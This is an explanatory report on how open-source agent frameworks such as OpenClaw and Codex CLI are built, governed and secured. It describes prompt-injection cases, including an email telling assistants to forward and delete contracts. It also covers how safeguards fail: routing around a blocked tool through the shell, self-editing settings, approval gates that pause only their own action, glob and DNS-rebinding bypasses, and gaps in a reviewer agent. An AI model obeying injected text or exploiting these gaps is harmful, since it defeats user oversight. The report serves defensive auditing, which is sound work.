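# Open-source LLM agent frameworks: how their safety is engineered and how outside researchers can improve it

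## How an agent framework works and what it controls

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An agent framework, also called a harness or scaffold, is the software around the model that turns some of that text into actions. It assembles the model's input, runs the operations specified in the model's output, and pauses for a person's decision when its rules require one. Many of the most used frameworks are open source, so anyone may read, run and change the code, including people outside the organisation behind it.

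In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven such systems, most of them coding agents, and identified seven parts: the loop that alternates between model and action, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of several agents, and the means of adding extensions. The smallest system, Mini-SWE-Agent, covers all seven in about 100 lines of Python. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The scores are self-reported and come from different models, but they suggest that a framework needs very little code to get work done. Mini-SWE-Agent's only safety measures are limits on cost and steps. A framework has further protections, such as a pause before deleting a file, only if its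 developers choose to build them.

### One run of the loop

Suppose a user connects an agent to an email account and writes, "Tidy my inbox. Archive the newsletters and leave anything I still need to answer." The agent has tools for searching, reading, archiving, deleting and sending mail.

The framework begins by assembling the context, which is the text the model will read. The user's request is a small part of it. According to Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the context in Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, also includes general instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each accepts, a description of the sandbox (the isolated environment that limits what commands can reach), the user's own standing instructions and the current folder. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through chat apps, adds several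 files that the user can edit, including one for instructions and one for long-term memory. The model controls none of this on the first pass. The user's configuration determines which tools and files are available, and the framework determines their order and length. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the framework shortens any of these files that exceeds 12,000 characters, unless the user raises the limit. This can matter for safety, because if the user's rule about never deleting mail is in the part that is removed, the model will not see it unless it opens the file.

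Next the framework sends the context to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request with a name and arguments, here perhaps "search mail" with the word "unsubscribe". The model chooses the tool and arguments, but its request has not yet affected the mailbox.

The framework then checks the call. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes a check that the arguments have the right form, and a point just before execution where a plugin can block the call. Whether the call is permitted depends mostly on the user's configuration. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the manual for a library built on the coding agent Claude Code, describes one list of tools that run automatically and another of tools that never run. In the library's default mode, a call to a tool on neither list goes to an approval function that the developer supplies, and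 the framework refuses the call if there is none. The inbox user might let searches run freely, require approval for archiving, and forbid deletion.

Other frameworks are less restrictive. When set up for a single trusted user, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which its developers describe as a deliberate choice about user experience. The same command from the same model could therefore need approval in one framework and run without it in another.

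If the framework refuses a tool call, it returns the refusal to the model as if it were the tool's result. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries another way or reports that it could not proceed. Trying another way is useful when the model archives messages instead of deleting them, but less useful if the user has blocked the delete tool and left a general command line open, because the model could run a script there to delete the same messages.

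Once a call passes, the framework runs it and adds the result to the context. A search returns a list of emails, so the context now contains text written by strangers as well as the user's request. The framework sends the whole context back to the model, which picks the next call. When the context grows too long, the framework replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. All five frameworks that *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examines do this. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) finds the same broad cycle in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, so the inbox example would run in much the same way on any of them.

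A run usually ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, such as "I archived 212 newsletters," so the model normally determines when the job is done. Limits can end the run earlier, but they are not always on. In Anthropic's library, the caps on the number of rounds and on spending are both off by default. OpenClaw allows each attempt by a model 48 hours, and if it switches to a backup model, the 48 hours start again. The user can also press Stop, which immediately withdraws the run's authority to use tools.

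The model proposes actions and usually declares the run finished, the framework carries out the actions and applies the checks, and the configuration sets what the checks allow. But the model can sometimes get the configuration changed. An OpenClaw agent may request lasting changes to its own settings, and under the default policy, called Full Access, the framework makes permitted changes without asking for approval. A person must approve them if the run is under a restricted policy. An outside researcher therefore has to find out what the settings are and who can change them.

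### Libraries, finished agents and extensions

The word "framework" covers two different products. One is a library that a developer imports to build an agent. In LangGraph, as Maierhöfer describes it in *Open-Source AI Agent Frameworks* (2026), the developer arranges the agent's steps in a graph whose connections determine which steps can follow which, and a run can pause for human input. In CrewAI, the developer gives several agents separate roles and a shared job. Neither library can do a task such as sorting email until someone writes a program for it, and that person decides where the program must wait for human approval.

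The other product is a finished agent, such as OpenClaw, OpenHands, Codex CLI or goose. Its developers have already chosen the defaults, and it can take a task once the user installs it and connects a model. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, Walt Powell, a security executive at the IT firm CDW, points out that agents built on LangChain, the family of libraries that includes LangGraph, usually sit inside applications that go through code review and other company controls. A person can install OpenClaw without any of those controls. For many users of finished agents, then, the developers' choice of defaults is the only safety review their setup gets.

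Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven finished agents, in roughly four million lines of code, imported a general-purpose agent library to run its loop. Fixing a library therefore does not protect users of every finished agent. A better approval gate in LangGraph, for example, does nothing for people who use Codex CLI. The distinction between libraries and finished agents is becoming less clear, since several finished agents now also come as libraries and OpenHands can run Codex CLI inside itself, but a researcher still has to ask which code a given user is running.

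Extensions add abilities to an agent. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the model can consult for a particular kind of task. A tool server gives the agent new operations, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Nine of the eleven systems support a common skill format, and eight support MCP. Extensions can also fall outside an agent's existing safeguards. Bolin states that Codex's sandbox applies to the command-line tool that Codex provides, while tools from MCP servers must supply their own safeguards. An inbox connection is the kind of extension that comes as an MCP server, so a user who has turned on the sandbox could reasonably but wrongly assume that it covers their email.

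### Four ways to lose the same email

After the run, the user opens the mailbox and finds that a contract is missing. The log shows one successful deletion. At least four different failures could explain this log entry.

The cause may be an ordinary bug in the mail tool, which deleted the message when the model asked to archive it. The fix is to correct the tool's code and add a test that would have caught the bug, since better instructions to the model would not prevent it.

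It may be prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. One of the newsletters contained a line telling AI assistants to forward any contracts to an outside address and delete the originals. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) traces the weakness to how the context is built. Trusted instructions and untrusted data arrive in one stretch of text, and the model often cannot reliably tell them apart. Letting only the owner message the agent does not solve this because, as OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns, the agent still reads email from other people.

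Newer models resist such attacks better than older ones. OpenClaw cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks in which success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone could be higher. OpenClaw also cites success rates above 80% against leading defences when attackers adapt to those defences.

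In another version of this case, nobody attacked the agent. The contract came from a company's bulk-mail address with an unsubscribe link at the bottom, and the model mistook it for a newsletter and interpreted "tidy" as permission to delete it. This is goal misinterpretation, in which the agent pursues something other than what the user meant. Filtering hostile text cannot help here because there was none. Asking the user a question, or keeping a firmer record of what the request did and did not include, might have helped.

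Finally, the user may have authorised the loss. They told the agent to delete everything older than a year and clicked yes at the approval prompt, and the contract was two years old. The model understood the request and the code carried it out correctly. A recoverable trash folder would help here, as would a prompt that named the contract among the 3,000 messages to be deleted. Maintainers may well refuse to treat a case like this as a security flaw, since the framework did what its user told it.

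The distinction matters because one safeguard rarely covers all four cases. An approval gate on deletion could catch the injected instruction and the misread request if the user reads the approval prompt. It would do little for a user who approves too readily, and it would miss the bug because the call that reached the gate was "archive". To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs to know what actions the agent took, what was in the model's context, and what the user wanted.

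### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The inbox user could try to prevent the loss by adding "Never delete email" to the agent's instructions. The framework would place that line in the context, and a good model would follow it most of the time. But nothing compels the model to follow it, because the line is just more text to weigh along with the request, the tool descriptions and whatever the newsletters contain. OpenClaw describes the safety text in its prompt as advisory and points users to tool policy, approvals and sandboxing for enforcement. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules of this kind "Pretty Please" requests. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) also holds that a mandatory check has to sit outside the model's discretion.

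An agent framework can enforce a rule in code. If the user's policy forbids the delete tool, the framework checks each call against the policy before running it and blocks any call to that tool, even if the model misinterprets the rule, fails to retain it or generates arguments against it.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured the difference in a simulated airline service desk. The agent had a written policy on matters such as which bookings customers may cancel, but the tools would carry out any properly formed request. With the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The researchers then added four short programs that checked each proposed change and the current records before allowing the change. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and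 a larger repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

GPT-4o mini is an old and cheap model, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. When the researchers tried the much stronger GPT-5.2, the checks still intervened in 43 of 250 runs and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat that experiment. It is unclear how often the newest models would break a written policy of this sort, but the block works the same way however often they do.

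Checks written in code can also fail, as the same study shows. Nearly all the improvement came from one check, on cancellations, which was right every time it fired. Another was right only 5% of the time. If a check crashed, the system let the call through, a design known as failing open. The researchers chose this design so that faulty checks would not block legitimate work. A framework with the opposite priority would refuse the call. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes more generally that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong because its author left out an exception or a fact.

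Prompt rules can also fail when the model lacks the facts they depend on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) deals with cases where those facts never enter the context. For example, if the company's lawyers have ordered staff to keep the contract but the order is recorded only in another system, the model cannot reliably obey it. A check in code could look up the order, but only if someone has connected the check to that system.

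Some wishes are hard to write as code. "Never delete" is easy, but "leave anything I still need to answer" requires judgement about each message, which a simple test of a tool call's arguments cannot provide. *Sapien* (2026) tries to combine a model's judgement with checks in code. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and the tool documentation and writes a policy for that task. Code then checks every call against the policy and returns refusals to the agent without involving the user. Because the policy is written before the agent opens any email, a hostile newsletter cannot influence it. However, the model may misunderstand the request when it writes the policy, and the code will then enforce that mistake.

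### Where the code lives

An outsider who wants to change any of this for other people has to use the usual tools and procedures of open source. A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. A licence is the legal text that sets out what others may do with the code, and an open-source licence lets them use, modify and share it. A maintainer is someone with the authority to accept changes into the project. A pull request is a proposed change submitted for a maintainer to review. A fork is a separate copy of the repository that its owner can develop without the original maintainers' permission.

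Suppose the inbox user now wants the agent to ask before every deletion. If the framework has a setting for that, they can protect themselves right away by turning it on. If it doesn't, they can fork the code and add one, but they must then merge every later security fix into their copy. To protect people who have never thought about deletion settings, they need a maintainer to accept a pull request that makes asking the default.

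## Who builds the frameworks and who decides what goes in

In spring 2023 two small programs made language-model agents famous. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT at the end of March. The user typed a goal, and AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in much the same loop as today's agents. It asked the user to approve every command unless the user switched on "continuous mode". A few days later the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, a short script that kept a to-do list. It called the model separately to do the top task, add new tasks and put the list in order. Both programs tended to get stuck repeating steps, and few people got dependable work out of them.

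Developers who wanted something steadier turned to libraries. Harrison Chase had started LangChain in autumn 2022, Microsoft's AutoGen and then CrewAI followed in 2023, and LangChain's makers added LangGraph in early 2024. Coding agents came next. University groups and volunteers released the first ones, SWE-agent and OpenDevin (now OpenHands), in spring 2024. Companies followed in 2025, with goose from the payments firm Block in January, OpenAI's Codex CLI in April and Google's Gemini CLI in June. OpenClaw, released that November, brought agents from the programmer's terminal to ordinary chat apps. AutoGPT is still active. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* links to advice from AutoGPT maintainer Nicholas Tindle on handling contributions from AI agents.

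AutoGPT prompted the user before each command, but this did not become standard practice, as OpenClaw's single-user default shows. Most of the widely used frameworks of 2026 belong to organisations with paid staff, rather than to individuals as the 2023 agents did. The person who can accept a change is often an employee of the organisation that owns the framework.

### Who can say yes to a change

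Most people install the official version of an open-source framework, even though anyone can fork it. An outsider who wants to change that version therefore needs to know who can accept the change and what that person's employer or funder would gain from it. The motives below are mostly inferences from how each owner makes money.

Start-ups such as LangChain and CrewAI give away a library and sell services around it. LangChain's main paid product, LangSmith, records what an agent did and helps developers test and deploy it. CrewAI sells companies a platform for running their agents. Venture investors have funded much of the work at both firms, and employees review outside pull requests and set the direction. Such firms have good reason to build features that corporate buyers ask about before signing, such as logs, access controls and a pause for human approval. They have less reason to make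 the free library's default settings stricter if that makes a newcomer's first demonstration harder to run. Outside researchers should also check whether an improvement would go into the free library or the paid product, since better logging in LangSmith doesn't help people who use only the free code.

AI laboratories publish frameworks mainly to bring customers to their models. OpenAI and Google release Codex CLI and Gemini CLI under a permissive licence and earn money from subscriptions and model use. Their own staff decide what goes in, and much of the planning happens inside the company. In early 2026, Codex CLI's contributor guide limited outside code to people the team had invited, though anyone could still report a problem. A laboratory has strong reason to pay for sandboxing and for defences against prompt injection, because an accident with the agent damages the model's reputation.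 It can also fix a failure by changing the framework or by training the model. However, it gains little from making the framework safer for use with a competitor's model.

When a large firm replaces a framework, outside contributors can have to redo their work, as the history of Microsoft's AutoGen shows. Microsoft's research division and its university partners developed AutoGen. In late 2024, several of its original creators left Microsoft's version to continue the project as a fork, AG2. In October 2025, Microsoft announced a successor, Agent Framework, which combined AutoGen with another of its libraries, and put AutoGen into maintenance mode. Anyone who had spent that summer improving AutoGen's approval gates would have had to start again in the successor's code. Microsoft makes its money from this work through its cloud business, so it is likely to assign staff to the identity checks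 and audit records its customers demand.

Academic groups work on a smaller scale. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford build SWE-agent and the much smaller Mini-SWE-Agent with research funding and students' time. A few people decide what goes in, and they can do so in an afternoon. They have good reason to make their experiments repeatable, but little reason to maintain an approval prompt for years after the paper is out. A small academic framework is a good place to test an idea before proposing it to a project with millions of users.

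### The Agentic AI Foundation

A foundation holds a project's name and assets so that no single company owns them. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation. At its launch, Anthropic contributed MCP, Block contributed goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. Member companies pay dues, and those that pay the most get seats on the board.

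The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists eight people. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services is the chair and April Kyle Nassi of Google is the treasurer. The others come from OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic, Bloomberg and Shopify, and the Shopify member represents the "gold" members, who pay less. All eight work for companies, not universities or safety organisations. None of them works for Block, even though Block contributed goose to the foundation.

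That matters less for a single pull request, because the board decides on budgets, membership and the admission of new projects, while each project makes its own technical decisions. In MCP, a substantial change starts as a written proposal, which the core maintainers accept or reject. The two levels share people, such as Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who sits on the board and is also an MCP core maintainer. Even so, an outsider who wants goose to ask before deleting files should approach goose's maintainers rather than the board. The board's members sell products that have to work together, so they have a common interest in paying for standards, for example on how an agent proves its identity to a tool. Their interest in a better approval prompt for one agent is much less obvious.

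Large firms have continued to donate agent software to bodies like this. ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia gave OpenShell, its software for running agents securely, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which is also part of the Linux Foundation. Nvidia is still closely involved and is working with Google to connect OpenShell to Google's system for running agents. A donation changes who has the final say over the software, but the engineers who know the code usually still work for the company that donated it.

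### OpenClaw's first year

In a founder-led project, one person makes the final decision, whatever procedure the project follows. Some of these projects write their procedure down. ZeroClaw, another open-source agent, handles larger changes through a "request for comments", a written proposal that people discuss before anyone writes the code. OpenClaw grew too quickly to develop much written procedure.

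Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, founded PSPDFKit, which makes software for handling documents. According to trend's *Chancen der KI*, he sold it to a New York private-equity investor in 2021 and then took three years off. He says he built the first version of the agent in about an hour. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the repository to 24 November 2025.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Steinberger launched the project as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic asked for a change, and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. OpenClaw Launchpad's *Peter Steinberger*, an unofficial page, adds two earlier names, warelay and clawdis. Anyone searching for old bug reports or advisories has to try at least the three better-attested names.

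By then the large companies had noticed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta approached Steinberger first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also got in touch, according to *trend*. On 15 February 2026 Altman announced Steinberger would join OpenAI. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's continued support. In a statement reprinted in Deccan Herald's *ChatGPT AI agents*, Steinberger said OpenAI already sponsored the project and had made strong commitments to let him spend time on it.

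OpenAI hired OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger, but did not buy the code. The code was already under the open-source MIT licence, so a rival could have forked it the same day. In March, Dave Morin, an investor who helped set up the foundation, said in This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026) that Steinberger would keep control of the official version's direction and that the foundation would supply the legal entity, the sponsors and the maintainers.

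### Who runs OpenClaw now

The foundation became public in July 2026. OpenClaw's announcement describes it as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, which may not pay out profits to owners. That status does not determine who makes technical decisions, but according to the announcement, Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". An older copy of OpenClaw's contributor file lists him as "Benevolent Dictator", a half-joking open-source term for a founder with the final say.

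It is harder to establish who sits on the board. AI Engineer's *OpenClaw*, a conference organiser's profile of the project, names Morin as chairperson. The foundation's announcement, signed by Morin and Steinberger, lists staff, donors and partners but no board members, so it is unclear who else has a seat or whether Steinberger does. All but the smallest American charities have to file a yearly tax return whose public version lists their directors. The foundation's first return is unlikely to appear before 2027, and until then outsiders will have to ask who could overrule Steinberger.

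The project's funding and staff are better documented. The announcement lists ten employees, six of them engineers, with Vincent Koc as chief architect. The University of Michigan is the largest donor and has opened an institute for agent research around the project. The other major donors listed are OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company, but the list gives no amounts. Companies also lend staff to the project. A report on maintainers' activity for 25 May 2026, apparently from OpenClaw (2026) itself, counts 45 people with access to the project's repositories. Those it calls "core staff" include at least three from Microsoft, two each from OpenAI, Atlassian and Tencent, and one from Red Hat.

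The report gives Steinberger's affiliation as the OpenClaw Foundation, although he works at OpenAI, so its list of employers understates OpenAI's weight. He accounted for between a quarter and a third of that day's recorded activity, depending on which of the report's two totals for him is right. One day is a small sample, but a project with 45 people on its access list can still depend heavily on one of them. Releases have become a little less dependent on him. In spring 2026 he wrote on OpenClaw's blog that he used to make every release alone and now worked on them with a second person from the foundation.

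The project has some independence from OpenAI. The foundation holds the project and pays its own engineers, its partners include rivals of OpenAI, and the licence lets anyone copy the code and develop it separately. But OpenAI employs the person who makes the project's decisions, gives the project money and free use of its models, and has a team under Steinberger, Claw Labs, that works on improvements for both OpenAI and the project. Nothing in the public record shows OpenAI overruling the project, but a proposal that OpenAI disliked would need the approval of an OpenAI employee.

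An outsider will deal with Steinberger only on the larger questions. OpenClaw's contributor file assigns parts of the code to named people, such as Ayaan Zaidi for Telegram, so a bug fix in the Telegram code probably has to go through Zaidi. The project's guide for maintainers points to a separate vision document that sets priorities and lists what not to merge. A new default that makes every user confirm deletions affects the whole product, so Steinberger would probably decide on it.

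### Which safety work OpenClaw's sponsors want

OpenClaw's sponsors have put real effort into security, and their own circumstances explain many of their choices. In *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*, Watt (2026) announced money for "enterprise readiness, governance, and runtime security". Red Hat, which sells software to large organisations, calls runtime security "non-negotiable for enterprise adoption" because long-running agents need deep access to internal systems. Atlassian and other companies have pushed for audit records, clearer identities for agents and safer storage of passwords. Tencent supplied full-time maintainers for security.

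Steinberger wrote in the same blog post that most of the hardening addresses multi-user threats that most people never face, and that some of it removed features for people who run OpenClaw on a single machine. The project did it anyway because companies now run the software in production. No company has a similar commercial reason to protect a home user whose agent misreads "tidy my inbox", so this looks like a gap that outside researchers could usefully fill.

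IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise*, from the German trade press, describes a separate platform of that name for organisations, with strict barriers between trusted and untrusted work and controls over an agent's whole lifecycle. OpenAI started the platform and then gave it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and Nvidia help develop it. In autumn 2026 it had not reached version 1.0, and the foundation recommended it only for internal trials. Version 2.0 of the ordinary product, released in late August, added sandboxing and approvals for individual requests but left them off by default, according to a press summary in Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation*, a profile on a jobs site.

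The maintainers' reason, as they told GitHub, is that users complained when they tightened the limits on which files the agent could reach, while looser limits exposed the project to security incidents. Steinberger himself told trend that he gives his private agents a lot of freedom, but that at work each agent has a "guardian", a second agent to which it must justify actions such as sending files. A researcher who proposes a stricter default will need to show the maintainers, who have heard from users on both sides, how much inconvenience the change causes.

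### Counting the users

By 26 August 2026, OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars, 81,000 forks and more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub. None of these numbers measures how many people run the software. A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add with one click, and it stays until they remove it. Forks are copies of the code, including many that nobody touches again. A commit is a saved change to the code.

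GitHub stars mostly measure attention. OpenClaw had 117,532 stars on 30 January 2026, about 359,000 by April according to its own GitHub page, and 388,000 in late August. It gained roughly 240,000 in the first interval and 29,000 in the second, which was longer. Use of the software did not necessarily slow too. People star a project when they hear about it, and by spring most people inclined to star OpenClaw had already heard of it.

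Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they overstate it because they include updates, reinstallations and automatic test systems that fetch a fresh copy on every run. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) treats 4.7 million downloads in one week as 4.7 million people. The foundation's own announcement claims "4.5 million new claws being born every week", which is close enough that it is probably based on downloads too. Simplify reports 106 releases in the 230 days before version 2.0, or about three a week. If every machine downloaded every release, 4.7 million downloads would come from about 1.5 million machines, some of them test systems. People who update less often would raise that estimate. The true number could be well above or below 1.5 million, but it is unlikely that 4.7 million new people start using OpenClaw each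 week.

Safety researchers most want to know how many active users an agent has, meaning people who ran it in the past week or month. This is also the hardest number to get for software that runs on people's own machines, because developers can count users only if the software sends data back. Other figures are poor substitutes. In February, Deccan Herald credited OpenClaw with a community of "more than 180,000 members", which was probably its number of stars. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* ranks OpenClaw 38th of 44 agents and finds no public code attributable to it, but the index looks for traces of agents in public repositories, where an assistant that sorts email would leave none. OpenClaw had more than 2,782 contributors by August, according to AI Engineer, but that figure counts people who change the software rather than those who use it. It can also mislead as a measure of contributions,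 because Koc told GitHub that some people copied others' pull requests to build up a record of accepted work.

How people use a framework matters as much as how many people use it. Codex CLI and goose users are mostly programmers, who tend to keep their work under version control and can often restore a file. OpenClaw users give their agents access to email, calendars, browsers and messages, and a sent message cannot be taken back. The foundation names Microsoft and Nvidia among the large firms that build on OpenClaw. Microsoft's Scout is a line of always-on office agents. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with OpenShell, and Siemens and others use it for engineering work. But according to IT-Administrator, the foundation concedes that few organisations really use long-running agents and that many IT departments forbid them. The response in China is also mixed. Infosecurity Magazine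 reports that government agencies and state firms warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices, while thousands of people attended a training session run by a health research centre in Shenzhen.

### Choosing a project to work on

A researcher with a few months available can start with a particular change, rather than with how well known a project is, and compare projects on four points.

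The reach of a change is the number of people whose agents would behave differently because of it. For a new default, that means people who install the new version and have never changed the setting themselves. The number of recent downloads gives a rough upper limit. Products built on the framework can add to the reach if their makers keep the default.

A researcher can best judge how open a project is to outside changes by looking up the last twenty or so outside pull requests that touched permissions or approvals and noting who decided on each and how long it took. Overall totals don't show this. OpenClaw's report for 25 May lists 242 pull requests opened and 176 merged, but it also lists 148 under Steinberger's name, so the totals are little help in estimating an outsider's chances of getting a change merged. Version 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, according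 to Simplify. That is better evidence that the project accepts work from outsiders, though most newcomers were presumably not asking to change a default.

Severity depends on what the agent can do on its default settings before a person sees it, and whether the user can undo it. Stability means how long the researcher's change will last. Frequent releases are a warning sign, and so is an announced successor, as in AutoGen's case. OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger* page lists a post about a "rough week" around two releases in April 2026, which suggests that the project's code can change while a contributor is still working on it.

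A high rating on one point does not make up for a very low one on another. For example, a fix that nobody will merge does not protect a project's users, however many there are. The table rates a foundation's agent, a laboratory's agent and a start-up's library on the four points. The ratings are rough judgements.

| | OpenClaw | Codex CLI | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | High: millions of downloads a week, number of users unknown, other firms' products build on it | High among programmers; OpenAI holds the usage figures | Indirect: people use applications that contain it, often on older versions |
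| Openness | Good for small fixes; Steinberger has the last word on broad changes | Low for code: staff decide, and in early 2026 outsiders needed an invitation | Moderate: company staff review outside pull requests |
| Severity | High: email, files and messages, with commands running unasked by default | Moderate: the sandbox limits commands but does not cover MCP tools | Depends on the tools the developer connects |
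| Stability | Low: about three releases a week, and functions moving out of the core into plugins | Moderate: one owner, frequent releases | High: version 1.0, of October 2025, came with a promise of no breaking changes before 2.0 |
| Sensible first step | A small fix in the permissions code | A failure report that staff can reproduce | An approval component that developers can reuse |

OpenClaw is the best choice for the change in the inbox example, which makes the agent ask before deleting. The harm is serious, the current default permits it, and the project accepts work from outsiders. The drawbacks are that the code changes quickly and that the researcher has to persuade one busy person that the extra click is justified. A researcher with a new general design for approval gates might do better with LangGraph, because its interface will probably still exist in a year, though each developer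 would have to choose to use the design. Codex CLI suits someone who is good at finding failures and content to let OpenAI's staff write the fix.

A new sponsor or a rewritten contributor guide can reverse such a ranking within a month, so it is worth checking openness again just before writing code.

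## Auditing a framework's safety features

To audit a framework's safety features, an auditor lists the ways the agent can act and the controls meant to limit those actions, then works out which controls cover which actions and looks for gaps. With an open-source project, anyone can do most of this by reading the documentation, settings and code. Reading shows where a control should apply, but experiments are needed to find out whether it works while an agent is running.

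### The trust model and the defaults

The auditor starts with the project's trust model, its statement of whom and what it trusts, because this also shows which protections the developers never meant to provide. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a personal assistant for one trusted operator. A program called the Gateway runs on that person's machine and holds the chat connections, settings and passwords. OpenClaw treats approval prompts as a check on what the operator intended, not as a barrier between hostile users. Two flatmates who share a Gateway therefore have little protection from each other, however many prompts they switch on. The documentation advises people who need that protection to use separate system accounts or machines. It also has a section headed "Not vulnerabilities by design", which an auditor should read before calling anything a flaw.

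Codex CLI has two main settings, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. The sandbox mode determines what a command can reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Codex recommends letting the agent edit files in folders under version control and using read-only mode in other folders, presumably because bad edits are harder to undo without version control.

The next step is to write down what a user gets without changing anything.

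| Default | Codex CLI, June 2026 | OpenClaw, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where shell commands run | In a sandbox that allows writing only in the current folder and temporary folders | Directly on the machine that runs the Gateway |
| When a person must approve | Before edits outside those folders or commands that need the network | Never, for shell commands |
| Network access for commands | Off | Whatever the machine allows |
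| Messages from strangers | No chat channels to protect | Most channels reply with a pairing code and ignore the message |

OpenClaw's *Security* calls the framework's defaults conservative. That is fair for who can reach the agent, since strangers mostly can't, but less so for what the agent can do once a message gets through or it opens a stranger's email.

### Every route to the same effect

A route is any way the agent can bring about a particular effect. To list the routes, an auditor can search the code for places where it deletes a file, starts a process or opens a network connection, then trace each one back to everything that can trigger it. There is usually more than one route. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agents and found overlapping routes to similar powers in 152 of them.

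Some routes are easy to miss because they don't appear in the list of tools. Xu and Chen note that OpenClaw can start work on a timer or periodically check for work. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) also describes a tool that starts further agents, possibly with different permissions, and an "elevated" mode with fewer restrictions. Many agents can run either interactively or from a script, and a check in the interactive mode may be missing when the agent runs from a script. Dai and colleagues found this possible gap in 123 projects.

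An agent that can edit its own settings can remove its own restrictions. Codex guards against this by making its settings folder read-only to sandboxed commands, even inside a project the agent may otherwise edit. It also protects the project's version-control folder this way, which holds the file history and can hold scripts that run automatically when someone commits a change.

### How each control works and where it stops

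An approval gate helps only if users understand what they are approving, and the request often omits the information they need. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) describes such a case in the coding agent Aider. A malicious project file presented a cloud service's internal address as a documentation page. Aider asked the user to confirm the fetch but did not check whether the address was internal, so the user could approve it believing it was a routine documentation request.

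Approval gates, which pause an action until a person approves it, also cover less than their names suggest. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact request and, where it can, to the file named in it, but it does not track everything a script may load when it runs, so a person who approves a script may not have approved all the code it runs. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports that in several frameworks a gate pauses only its own action, so another action started in the same step can finish while the person is still deciding. How carefully people read approval requests is a separate design problem.

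OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option in Codex that sends approval requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. The reviewer checks whether an action would steal data, search for passwords, do lasting damage to security or be destructive. If the reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the action does not run. But it receives only requests that would otherwise go to the user, so anything the sandbox allows goes ahead without review.

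A permission policy is a set of rules that the framework checks before each call, and it works without human supervision. Its weakness is that the rules usually describe the request rather than its effect, which is what the user cares about. GitLab's database of security advisories lists a past flaw of this kind in OpenClaw. The framework allowed a few supposedly safe commands on the condition that they named no files. But it checked each command before the shell had replaced shorthand, such as an asterisk, with real file names, so a command could pass the check and then run with file names in it.

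A sandbox avoids that problem because the operating system enforces its limits on the running program, however the model worded the command. Codex uses mechanisms built into macOS and Linux for this. When an OpenClaw user turns on the standard container sandbox, commands have no network access, cannot change the container's system files and run without administrator rights. If the configuration requires a sandbox and none is available, OpenClaw blocks the command instead of running it on the host.

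However, a sandbox does not prevent harmful actions within the access it grants. An agent allowed to edit a project folder can also delete everything in it. A sandbox also does not protect data stored inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can send out anything stored there, including the user's Codex credentials.

Domain rules restrict which sites an agent can contact. In Codex, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access, and domain rules apply only if the user also turns on a separate filter, which is off by default. The filter then blocks every outside site the user has not listed. An attacker who controls a domain name may still be able to point it to a public address during the filter's check and a private one afterwards. OpenAI states that the check reduces this risk without eliminating it. Domain rules also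 don't limit what the agent sends to a listed site, so if anyone can post on that site, the agent can post private files there.

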